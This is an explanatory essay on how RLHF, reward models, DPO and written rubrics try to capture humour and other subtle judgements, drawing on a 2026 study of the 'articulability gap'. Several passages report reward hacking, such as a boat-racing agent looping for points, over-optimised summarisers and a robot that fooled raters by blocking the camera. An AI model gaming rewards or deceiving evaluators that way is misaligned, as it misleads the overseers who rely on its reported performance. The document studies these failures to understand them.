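# Whether Human Preference Rankings and Loss Functions Can Capture Humour, Ethics and Safety

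## Loss functions, rewards and human rankings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers show people several answers to the same request, ask which is best, and adjust the system to give more answers like the ones people chose. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, this was the accepted way to turn a raw language model, which continues a text by predicting the next word, into an assistant. The method suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than define. For example, most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, though few could write down the rule they used.

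### A number to reduce

A *loss function* is a formula that gives a number for how badly a model is doing. Training changes the model's parameters, which are its internal settings, in small steps to reduce that number. If a model predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be 18 degrees and the thermometer reads 21, the error is 3 and the squared error is 9. A prediction of 20 would have given a squared error of only 1. People can disagree about whether to square the error, which gives one large error more weight than several small ones with the same total, but the thermometer reading gives the right answer.

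It is hard to write a formula for whether a joke is funny. A programmer could count the puns, measure how improbable the last line is, or compare the joke with a collection of jokes that have made people laugh. But it is easy to think of a text that would score well on any of these measures and amuse nobody.

A raw language model already has a loss function that suits its purpose. The model reads a great deal of text, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that a model should know that half of all people believe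 some misconception, but should not repeat the misconception in half of its answers. *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* (2022), an introduction from Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, says that writing a better loss for qualities such as creativity or truthfulness "seems intractable".

### Rewards, and what to do without one

Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, trains the system to increase a reward instead of reducing a loss. A *reward function* is a formula that scores how good an output or action is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F, another target the designer can write down. The thermostat begins by switching the heater on and off at random, receives more reward for heating a cold room than for heating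 a warm one, and after many rounds settles on a sensible policy for when to turn the heater on.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses tasks for which designers cannot write a suitable reward function. If a robot has to scramble an egg, for example, its reward must be a function of its sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. A simple approximation will often produce behaviour that earns the reward but isn't what the designer wanted. Christiano and colleagues used human judgements instead. A contractor watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot trained to do what the network scored highly. With about an hour of human time, the robot learned to do a backflip, for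 which Christiano and colleagues saw no clear way to write a reward function. The contractors only had to recognise a good attempt and did not need to know how to do a backflip or make the robot do one.

Three terms from this experiment recur in later work. A *rater* is a person who compares or scores outputs. A *preference ranking* is a rater's ordering of two or more outputs for the same prompt, from better to worse. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on such judgements to predict which outputs people would favour. Developers use it as a reward function.

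### RLHF step by step

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI developed the version that others copied, for which they started with GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, and hired about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. For each of some 33,000 further prompts, the imitating model then produced several answers, and a rater ranked between four and nine of them. Ranking uses a rater's time efficiently, because an ordering of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and an ordering of nine contains 36. It also avoids the need for absolute scores, such as marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues had tried absolute scores in early experiments and found that people could not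 give them consistently.

The next step was to train the reward model, a language model whose last layer has been replaced so that it takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two answers' numbers into the probability that a rater would choose one over the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90 per cent and about 2.3 if it was 10 per cent. Training reduces the average loss over all the pairs.

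In the last step the language model practises against the reward model. It receives a prompt, with no human judgement attached, and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score has one deduction. In the notation of Ziegler and colleagues, slightly adapted, the quantity that training increases is

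$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer and *r* the reward model's score. The fraction compares how likely the model now is to write that answer with how likely it was at the start of this stage, and developers set β to decide how much a departure costs. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was loses about 2.3β.

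The penalty for drifting is needed because the reward model was trained only on the kind of answers the starting model writes, and its scores are unreliable on other kinds. Hugging Face warned that without the penalty, training can end in gibberish that scores highly, which is an extreme case of over-optimisation. The penalty can also help define the task. In one of Ziegler's experiments the raters judged only the style of a passage, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

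### What the rankings replace

Training on human rankings still uses a loss function. Programmers write both the loss that trains the reward model and the quantity that the language model then maximises, and each fits on one line. They no longer write the measure of quality, the *r* in the formula. It used to be a hand-made rule, such as a count of puns or of words shared with a reference text, and it is now a network with billions of parameters that developers train on raters' choices.

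The claim that nobody can write a loss function for humour is true in the sense that nobody has a formula that takes in a joke and outputs how funny it is. But it is possible to write a loss function for predicting which joke a rater will pick, because the prediction can be compared with the rater's actual pick. The difficulty is then whether the pick fairly measures how funny the joke is.

Rafailov and colleagues later showed that developers can drop the separate reward model and put the rankings straight into a loss function on the language model, a method they called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Their argument begins with a known formula that describes exactly the best possible language model for any reward function, with the drift penalty included. The formula scales the starting model's probability for each answer up or down according to the answer's reward. Computing that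 model directly is impractical because the calculation runs over every answer the model could write.

However, the description also works in reverse. The change in an answer's probability between the starting model and the trained model gives the reward for which the trained model would be the best one, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to that prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, because the comparison depends only on the difference between their rewards. The resulting loss falls when the model raises the probability of the answer the rater preferred, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises the probability of the other answer. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's text could become incoherent.

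In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the older procedure at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. But it has not displaced reinforcement learning. Lambert judges that the more laborious methods "continue to win out", but admits that their advantage is hard to quantify. In both approaches, the raters' choices are the only source of information about humour or decency.

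### Did it work?

Early results were good but came with warnings. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to teach GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to continue stories in a given style, and raters preferred the result to the untrained model's text 86 per cent of the time. When they used 60,000 comparisons to teach summarisation, the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones written by people, possibly because some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers concluded that when the same pool of raters both trains and tests a model, a good result shows that the model fits their judgements but leaves open whether those judgements capture what people care about.

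*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compares a reward model learned from people's choices with ROUGE, a standard formula that scores a summary by its overlap with one a person wrote. People judged the summaries produced by training on the reward model to be better than those produced by training on ROUGE. This is about as direct a test as possible of the narrow question of whether choices can beat a hand-made formula, though ROUGE is a crude formula and someone might devise one that does better.

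Ouyang and colleagues made the method famous with their InstructGPT models. Raters preferred the answers of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising (21 per cent against 41 per cent), but it showed no improvement on tests of social bias.

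Imitating the contractors' written answers had already brought a large gain, and the rankings added a further one. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred the model at about the same rate as those who had. The reward models correctly predicted raters' choices about 72 per cent of the time for raters whose choices they had learned from and about 70 per cent for others, close to the 73 per cent or so of the time that raters agreed with each other. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Even within that group, priorities depended on the instructions, with raters putting helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

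### Preference data in 2026

Developers no longer follow InstructGPT's original recipe, and they now combine rankings with other training signals. The biggest addition is the automatically checkable reward, where a program verifies the answer to a sum or a piece of code without a human rater. Lambert's textbook describes the shift. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, relied mainly on large-scale training on checkable problems, with preference-based reward models added towards the end to refine the results.

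*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes one reward system for tasks that a program can verify and another for tasks it cannot. The second relies on a reward model trained on pairs of answers, with much the same kind of loss as in 2022. A language model grades long research reports against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

That last arrangement is a form of AI feedback, in which a model replaces the rater, and one reason for using it is to save money. Lambert's *Preference Data* puts a smaller contract for human comparisons at around $500,000, and notes that many newcomers avoid the expense by using AI judgements or someone else's reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe published in September, took the prompts from a well-known collection of human comparisons, but left the human choices out of the training and used an existing open reward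 model for every score. Lambert says that people outside the companies don't know how much of the preference data behind the leading commercial models still comes from humans.

Where a program can check a model's answers, developers now train mainly on rewards from those checks. No program can verify that a joke is funny, that an apology is decent or that a refusal was right, so models still learn these things from human judgement or from another model's imitation of it. This raises two questions. The first is whether a loss function can express such judgements in the strong sense, as a formula or set of criteria for the quality itself. The second is whether a model trained on rankings instead learns what people care about, or only what paid raters tend to choose when several answers appear on a screen.

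## Whether a subtle judgement can be written down

Someone who says that nobody can write a loss function for humour may mean one of three things. They may mean that no function could represent the judgement. They may mean that a suitable function exists but nobody knows how to write it. Or they may mean that somebody could write a decent measure, but it would stop working once a system was trained to score well on it.

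Writers often conflate these claims because one example can illustrate several of them. Christiano and colleagues' example of a robot scrambling eggs shows both how hard it is to write a reward and how dangerous it is to optimise a rough one. But the claims have different consequences. If no function could represent humour, reward models would fail too, whereas if people merely cannot write the function, a network might still learn it from their choices.

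### Functions that already predict judgements

The argument that no function could capture a subtle judgement relies on the fact that a function always returns the same output for the same input. Whether a joke is funny depends on who tells it, who is listening and whether they have heard it before. So the same joke deserves different scores on different occasions, but a function of the joke alone can only give it one.

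These premises are true, but they only rule out functions whose sole input is the words of the joke. A function can also take the teller and the audience as inputs. *Preference Transformer* (2023) gives a simple example of how much the inputs matter. It used 300 human judgements to train a simulated robot to do two backflips in a single jump. The training failed when the reward function received only the current moment, because one moment does not show how many times the robot has already turned. It succeeded when the function also received the earlier frames.

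Judgements that people have already made can always be written down as a function, because a table that lists each case with its verdict is one. Where people answer inconsistently, the table can list probabilities. Such a table is useless, though, because it doesn't predict verdicts on new cases. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a reward model could do so after training it on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries of news articles, which it had never trained on, the larger version picked the same summary as a rater 66.5 per cent of the time, while raters agreed with one another 66.9 per cent of the time.

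The researchers also asked raters to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1 per cent of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 82.8 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher in 97 per cent of cases. But it systematically overrated length. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edit 76.4 per cent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

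A function can therefore agree with a rater about as often as another rater does, at least on short summaries. This is a modest standard, since two raters disagreed on a third of the pairs, and humour may be harder. But it is enough to refute the claim that a function cannot, in principle, capture a subtle judgement. We can only find out how well a function does on jokes or apologies by testing it.

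### The two-hour formula

A better argument supports the claim that nobody can write the function. To write it, a designer has to know which features matter and how much weight each deserves. People often judge well without knowing either, so someone who can judge may still be unable to write the function. *GPT-2 Preference Learning*, an essay on the website Gwern.net, applies this to poetry. It proposes learning from readers' choices instead of defining good poetry or hoping that a network will infer what it is from a large mix of good and bad verse.

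The standard example is the backflip of Christiano and colleagues, which took about 900 comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the work, called a backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Yet a footnote to the same post prints a hand-written reward function for it. In ordinary notation it is

$$\text{reward} = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

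where *b* is the speed at which the robot rotates backwards, *h* is its height, *v* measures how hard its motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving, and *s* is its backward speed. Rotation multiplies everything else, so a robot that jumps high without turning earns nothing. Once it is turning, it earns a little more for doing so high up and with vigour.

The formula took two hours to write, and a robot trained on it learned to flip. OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons, which had taken less than an hour of human time. This was an informal judgement of two animations, and the researchers had made the backflip comparisons themselves, so the flip they found more elegant had been trained on their own taste.

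The backflip is therefore weaker evidence than people often take it to be. *DIY RLHF*, a tutorial on the forum LessWrong, uses it to illustrate that specifying a reward function "may be impossible" for some tasks, but OpenAI had written a reward function for the backflip in an afternoon. The example supports only the narrower claim that the designers could write down what makes something a backflip but failed to write down what makes one look good. Specifying humour or decency is more like the second problem.

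Designers can sometimes get further if they keep revising the formula. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* describes how a team trained agents for a racing game to respect racing etiquette. They started with a penalty for every collision, tested the agents against strong human racers, and refined the reward until the agents behaved properly and still raced competitively. Sportsmanship is a fairly subtle notion, and the formula captured enough of it to be useful. But the team needed people who could tell them when the formula was wrong, and a reward model also depends on such people.

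### Scores that stop working

The argument about optimisation starts from a written measure that agrees with quality in the cases its designer had in mind. Training then searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be something the designer never thought of. There is no reason to expect the measure to agree with quality in that case. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

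OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, but its agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

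Nobody had tried to specify the goal in the boat race, so the story does not prove that people cannot specify what they want, though it is often cited as proof. The score came with the game, and it worked well enough for human players because nearly all of them want to finish the course. A reward for finishing quickly would have been easy to write down. The boat race shows that a measure can work for years under one kind of use and fail at once under another, even when the goal is easy to state.

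ROUGE, the word-overlap formula for scoring summaries, stopped predicting raters' preferences as the summaries improved. Stiennon and colleagues tested it without training a model on it. When they compared summaries from models that had only imitated human writing, ROUGE picked the same summary as raters about 57 per cent of the time. On better summaries from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, while their reward models still agreed with raters 62 per cent of the time.

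They then generated larger and larger pools of summaries for each post and kept the summary that a given measure scored highest. As the pools grew, raters' opinion of the summaries ROUGE selected peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than their opinion of those the reward models selected.

The learned measure also failed eventually. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a model very hard to score well on an early reward model, its summaries got worse while their predicted quality rose, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to raters' preferences. Human evaluators can be fooled too. OpenAI reports that a robot meant to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people giving feedback.

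Optimisation is therefore a problem for every proxy, whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it. Learned measures have one practical advantage: people can keep correcting them by making more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on comparisons from the start of training captured only part of the goal. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies never ended. They solved this by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent changed. A programmer can also revise a formula, as Sony AI's team did, but has to work out what to change each time.

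### Knowing more than one can tell

The designers of the backflip reward ran into a problem that Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He called the part that people cannot tell *tacit knowledge*.

The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished kinds of tacit knowledge by their origin. Somatic tacit knowledge comes from a body that has learned to do something, such as keep a bicycle upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. People acquire it by taking part in the group's life, and its norms shift too often for anyone to write them down. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of a genuine love letter. If someone published a reliable recipe for one, letters that followed it would soon stop counting as genuine. Much humour seems to work the same way, since a joke that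 everyone can construct by rule is usually no longer funny. Moral particularists hold the related view that no set of principles settles what is right in every case.

The obvious objection is that someone may later state a rule that nobody can state today. A failed attempt is evidence only about the people who tried and the vocabulary they had. Musicians, for example, played in tune before anyone could describe the ratios between notes. No experiment can show that some knowledge can never be put into words, because it would have to rule out every future description.

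One reply, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, is that writing more rules does not remove the need for judgement, because somebody still has to decide how each rule applies. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

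This reply works well against formulas, but it is weaker against criteria written in ordinary language if the reader already has some of the judgement the criteria leave out. For most of the history of computing, no machine could supply that missing judgement. Language models now can, to an extent, so writing a judgement down for a machine no longer has to mean reducing it to a formula.

### Criteria in words

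Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI* in 2022. The developers write a list of principles in plain language, called the constitution, and a language model applies them. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers use these choices, instead of human raters' choices about harm, to train a reward model.

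A rubric works more directly. A language model acting as judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is often a weighted sum of the scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)$$

Here *s* is the judge's score for answer *y* to prompt *x* on criterion *i*, and *w* is the weight of that criterion. This resembles an older, hand-written reward function, and anyone can read it and argue with it. But its criteria are phrases such as "compares to appropriate baselines", each of which depends on the judge's understanding. Some developers also use such rules for safety, where they can state at least part of what a good refusal contains.

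Spangher and colleagues write that by 2026 these methods had become central to training, and that human comparisons had become too expensive to collect as tasks grew longer and more varied. Rubric writing has also become partly automatic. In RL-XAR, a method from 2026, one model writes a rubric and a judge uses it to score texts by human experts and by models. Another model then revises the instructions for writing rubrics, based on where the scores failed to separate the expert texts from the model texts. Finally, a writing model trains against the best rubric.

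Spangher and colleagues tried the rubric-writing part of this method on jokes. Revising the rubric made it better at separating popular from unpopular jokes among the 48 used for the revisions, but not among other jokes. Even so, the first rubric's eight criteria predicted popularity almost as well as a list of 74 that the researchers had assembled with much more effort.

### An attempt to measure what criteria miss

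In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues at Stanford and the University of Toronto published a study whose main purpose was to find out how much of people's judgement such criteria fail to capture. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them, covering coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour, and divided this material into 42 prediction tasks.

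The researchers used decisions that people had made for their own reasons, rather than judgements from paid raters, and sorted them into three types. Some were verdicts by a gatekeeper, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Some were selections by experts, such as prizes. The rest were community votes, which they took to include citations as well as upvotes.

For each task they tried to predict the outcome with three kinds of model:

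- The first used only programs, which can check whether code passes its tests or how long a text is.
- The second added criteria in words, each scored by a language model.
- The third, which they call the full model, was a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. It could pick up anything in the text that helped, whether or not anyone could name it.

They measured success by the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, which is 0.5 for guessing. For story upvotes on a Reddit writing forum, programs reached 0.609, programs and criteria together 0.665, and the full model 0.792. The full model therefore beat guessing by 0.292, and programs and criteria together beat it by 0.165, about 57 per cent as much. The remaining 43 per cent is the *articulability gap*. The table gives the same calculation for other tasks, using the best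 result for each kind of model.

| Outcome to predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share covered by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of a code contribution | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
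| Upvotes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Agency response to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| News outlets' use of press releases | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |

In an analysis of nineteen tasks, fiction and peer review had the largest gaps, averaging 39 per cent of what was predictable. Humour, code, mathematics, public comments on regulations and press releases averaged between 11 and 15 per cent. Even in mathematics, programs that checked correctness were nearly useless for predicting which answer the person asking would accept. That person apparently wanted something besides a correct answer, such as a clear and brief argument, and written criteria captured much of that.

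### Criteria nobody has thought of yet

A gap of this kind means little if the researchers overlooked some good criteria, and the old objection is that somebody might state those criteria tomorrow. To address this, Spangher and colleagues used several automatic methods to propose criteria. Most of these methods work by showing a language model examples of winners and losers and asking it what distinguishes them. They also drew on more than 53,000 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guides and community rules.

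To estimate what the search had missed, they borrowed a technique from ecology called capture–recapture. If nearly every fish in today's net carries a tag from an earlier catch, the lake probably holds few fish that nobody has caught. In the same way, if the latest round of proposals mostly repeats earlier ones, few criteria remain to be found. Let μ be the fraction of proposals in the latest round that are new, and G the improvement in prediction that the search has produced. If a fraction μ of the criteria is still missing, and the rest were worth G, then at the same rate the missing ones are worth

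$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For story upvotes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, which gives about 0.009. The gap was 0.127, so the missing criteria would close only about 7% of it.

The estimate makes the doubtful assumption that undiscovered criteria are worth no more than discovered ones. The researchers tested this by stopping their searches early and checking whether later gains stayed within the estimate. The main text reports that they did at all 30 stopping points, but the appendix reports only 18, with most failures early in a search. More damagingly, on ten of thirteen tasks, adding criteria found by other published methods produced a larger improvement than the researchers had estimated was left.

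Over those thirteen tasks, the average gap was 38 per cent with the researchers' own criteria. It fell to 21 per cent when they pooled everybody's criteria and added the allowance for undiscovered ones. So nearly half of what had looked inexpressible could be written down, or at least fell within the allowance. But a gap remained on most tasks even with the allowance, and without it no combination of criteria matched the full model on any task.

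They also checked that the full model was not relying on irrelevant clues, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. Removing the influence of about 70 such features lowered its score on story upvotes from 0.79 to about 0.74, still well above the level of about 0.67 where the criteria stopped improving. Better judges, wording and ways of combining the criteria made only small differences. The large gap in fiction largely remains after these checks.

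The gap in peer review is less secure. For paper acceptance, the full model's advantage disappeared once the researchers removed the influence of irrelevant features. For selection for special presentation and for citations, they say that further searching could still narrow the gap. The citation gap is still large, perhaps partly because a paper's standing depends on what else people published at the time, which no list of criteria applied to one paper can take into account. When the researchers gave the criteria model information about how similar papers had fared, the citation gap shrank by 46 per cent.

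### Is humour easy to put into words?

The study's introduction seems inconsistent about humour. It groups humour with fiction and peer review, where criteria cover 61 to 85 per cent of the predictable preference, rather than with code, mathematics, journalism and law, where they cover at least 85 per cent. But it also calls humour "highly articulable", which surprised the researchers, who had expected it to be one of the hardest fields.

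The results tables show how both statements can be true. The median humour task is at 85 per cent, the top of one range and the bottom of the other, so humour could have gone in either group. Humour stands out because programs alone cover only 30 per cent. Criteria for a good joke can apparently be stated, but a language model has to apply them.

However, the median comes from five tasks whose shares vary widely. They work out at roughly 68, 81, 85, 88 and 96 per cent. The highest and lowest both concern whether moderators removed a post from a humour forum, which depends more on the forum's rules than on whether anyone laughed. Spangher and colleagues call the highest figure unstable because a single slice of the data accounts for much of it.

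The 88 per cent figure is for a contest in which the writers of a television show picked the best entries, and it conflicts with another part of the study. In the comparison of search methods, criteria for the same contest scored at most 0.579 after an allowance for undiscovered criteria, while the full model scored 0.732. Those scores would put the share at about a third, and the gap between them was the largest among the thirteen tasks compared.

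The best remaining evidence comes from upvotes on the Reddit forum r/Jokes. For these voters, written criteria capture most of what a model can learn from the text of a joke. The share is 85 per cent in the main results and ranges from 77 to 95 per cent in the comparison of methods, depending on whose criteria are counted.

One of the two strongest criteria, misdirection followed by a reveal, explains how many jokes work. The other, "virality/shareability", amounts to asking the judge whether people will like the joke, and a judge that has read much of the internet can make a fair guess. This criterion names the judgement without describing how the language model makes it. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as articulable depends on the judge.

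### More judges, wider gaps

Across the study, criteria captured experts' selections best and community votes worst. Within academic research, they captured 64 per cent of what was predictable about special presentations and prizes, 61 per cent about acceptance and 58 per cent about citations. The gap tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgement (correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, since a large group may share norms that none of its members could state.

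The correlation is weaker support than it sounds. Only 28 of the dataset's 42 tasks have the models needed to calculate a gap. According to an appendix, the number of judges largely reflects whether a task is a verdict, a selection or a vote. Community votes have a further problem, because the number of people who upvoted a story is what the model has to predict.

Other explanations also fit. The average gap was 30 per cent for judgements of whole compositions, such as stories and papers, and 13 per cent for judgements of answers to a stated problem. This may be because an answer has a purpose, which gives every judge some of the same criteria. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so this explanation is also tentative.

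A large crowd may also contain smaller groups with different standards. When Spangher and colleagues fitted one set of weights to moderators' decisions on four forums for longer writing, programs and criteria together scored 0.606. Fitting the same criteria to each forum separately gave scores from 0.696 to 0.837. Most of what had seemed impossible to put into words about these decisions was disagreement between the forums' moderators about which criteria mattered. The same approach did not close the gap in eight other tasks, including story upvotes, so disagreement between groups explains only some of the gaps.

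### What the gap could be

Spangher and colleagues say they have ruled out several competing explanations for the gap but have not shown that it is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. The gap is the difference between two kinds of model, and either could improve. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might produce criteria that the automatic search missed. However, the full model for fiction was still improving as it saw more data, which would widen the gap.

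The outcomes are also imperfect evidence of quality. Citations measure attention, and a project may turn down good code because it has other priorities. When two people read texts with large gaps to see what the texts had in common, they often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. They could name these qualities easily but found it difficult to describe them precisely enough for a judge to detect.

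The gap, whatever it consists of, affects which texts a model would choose. The researchers looked at texts people had picked from a group, such as one of several answers to a question. When the full model and the criteria disagreed about stories, the full model matched people's choice one and a half times as often as the criteria did. For citations, it did so more than four times as often. The full model did better in 13 of 16 tasks.

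They also used both models to rank stories written by AI. In one example, the top-ranked story under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had plenty of escalation. The full model's top-ranked story was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth of 22. Over all the stories, the full model's top-ranked stories ranked higher under the criteria than the criteria's top-ranked stories did under the full model. A system trained on the criteria might therefore drift away from qualities the criteria leave out, but the researchers have not yet trained one to test this.

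These results favour learning from judgements over relying on written criteria alone, at least for fiction. They support RLHF less clearly, because the full model learned from readers' and editors' ordinary behaviour, whereas RLHF raters compare answers because they are asked to. Spangher and colleagues suspect that people who know they are being observed fall back on reasons they can state, and they advise against returning to paid comparisons for this purpose.

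## What a ranking records and what it leaves out

When a rater picks the funnier of two jokes, the record contains the prompt, both jokes and the choice. It does not contain how funny either joke was, how much funnier the chosen one was or why the rater chose it. Reinforcement learning still needs a number for each joke. The Bradley–Terry model produces one by making assumptions about how people choose, and those assumptions limit what a reward model can learn from rankings.

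### From choices to scores

The model gives each joke a positive strength, written γ. The probability that people prefer joke A to joke B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \gamma_B}$$

If A is three times as strong as B, people choose it three times out of four. Reward models use the logarithm of the strength, *r* = ln γ, because a network can then output any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength gives

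$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts a score gap into the probability that people prefer A. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer A.

To find the scores, developers look for the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert explains, this amounts to reducing the loss

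$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where *N* is the number of comparisons, *y_w* is the answer the rater chose for prompt *x*, and *y_l* is the answer the rater rejected.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a close relative of this model in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He supposed that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever option seems better at the time. If the impressions of A and B follow bell curves with averages μ and spreads *s*, then

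$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the logistic version to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 for the "playing strengths" of competitors. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

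In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. The axiom extends the model from pairs to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a choice of the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. But the axiom can fail when options resemble each other. Suppose someone choosing between a pun and an anecdote picks each half the time. If the list gains a second copy of the pun with one word changed, the axiom implies that the anecdote's share falls to a third, even though the person likes the anecdote as much as before.

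### Three jokes

Suppose people prefer joke A to joke B 75 per cent of the time, and joke B to joke C 75 per cent of the time. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, so A scores about 2.20 above C. The model must predict that people prefer A to C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Thurstone's formula gives 91 per cent if the spreads are equal, so the prediction depends little on the exact shape of the curve. It depends much more on the assumption that both comparisons measure distance along the same line.

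People may not choose like that. A and B might be puns of different quality, and B and C might be jokes about the same politician, while A and C have so little in common that people pick between them by mood and split evenly. Or the preferences might be circular, with C beating A 75 per cent of the time. The table shows the Bradley–Terry model's best fit in each case if raters compare every pair equally often.

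| Pattern | People's choices: A over B, B over C, A over C | Best-fitting predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One scale | 75%, 75%, 90% | 75%, 75%, 90% |
| Even split | 75%, 75%, 50% | 58%, 58%, 67% |
| Circle | 75%, 75%, 25% | 50%, 50%, 50% |

The best fit always predicts the same total number of wins for each joke as in the data. In the even-split case, matching these totals makes all three predictions wrong. In the circle, each joke wins half of its comparisons, so the three scores are equal and the reward model predicts that people are indifferent between the jokes, even though they have clear preferences. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as for tossing a coin, whereas a predictor using the true frequencies would reach 0.56.

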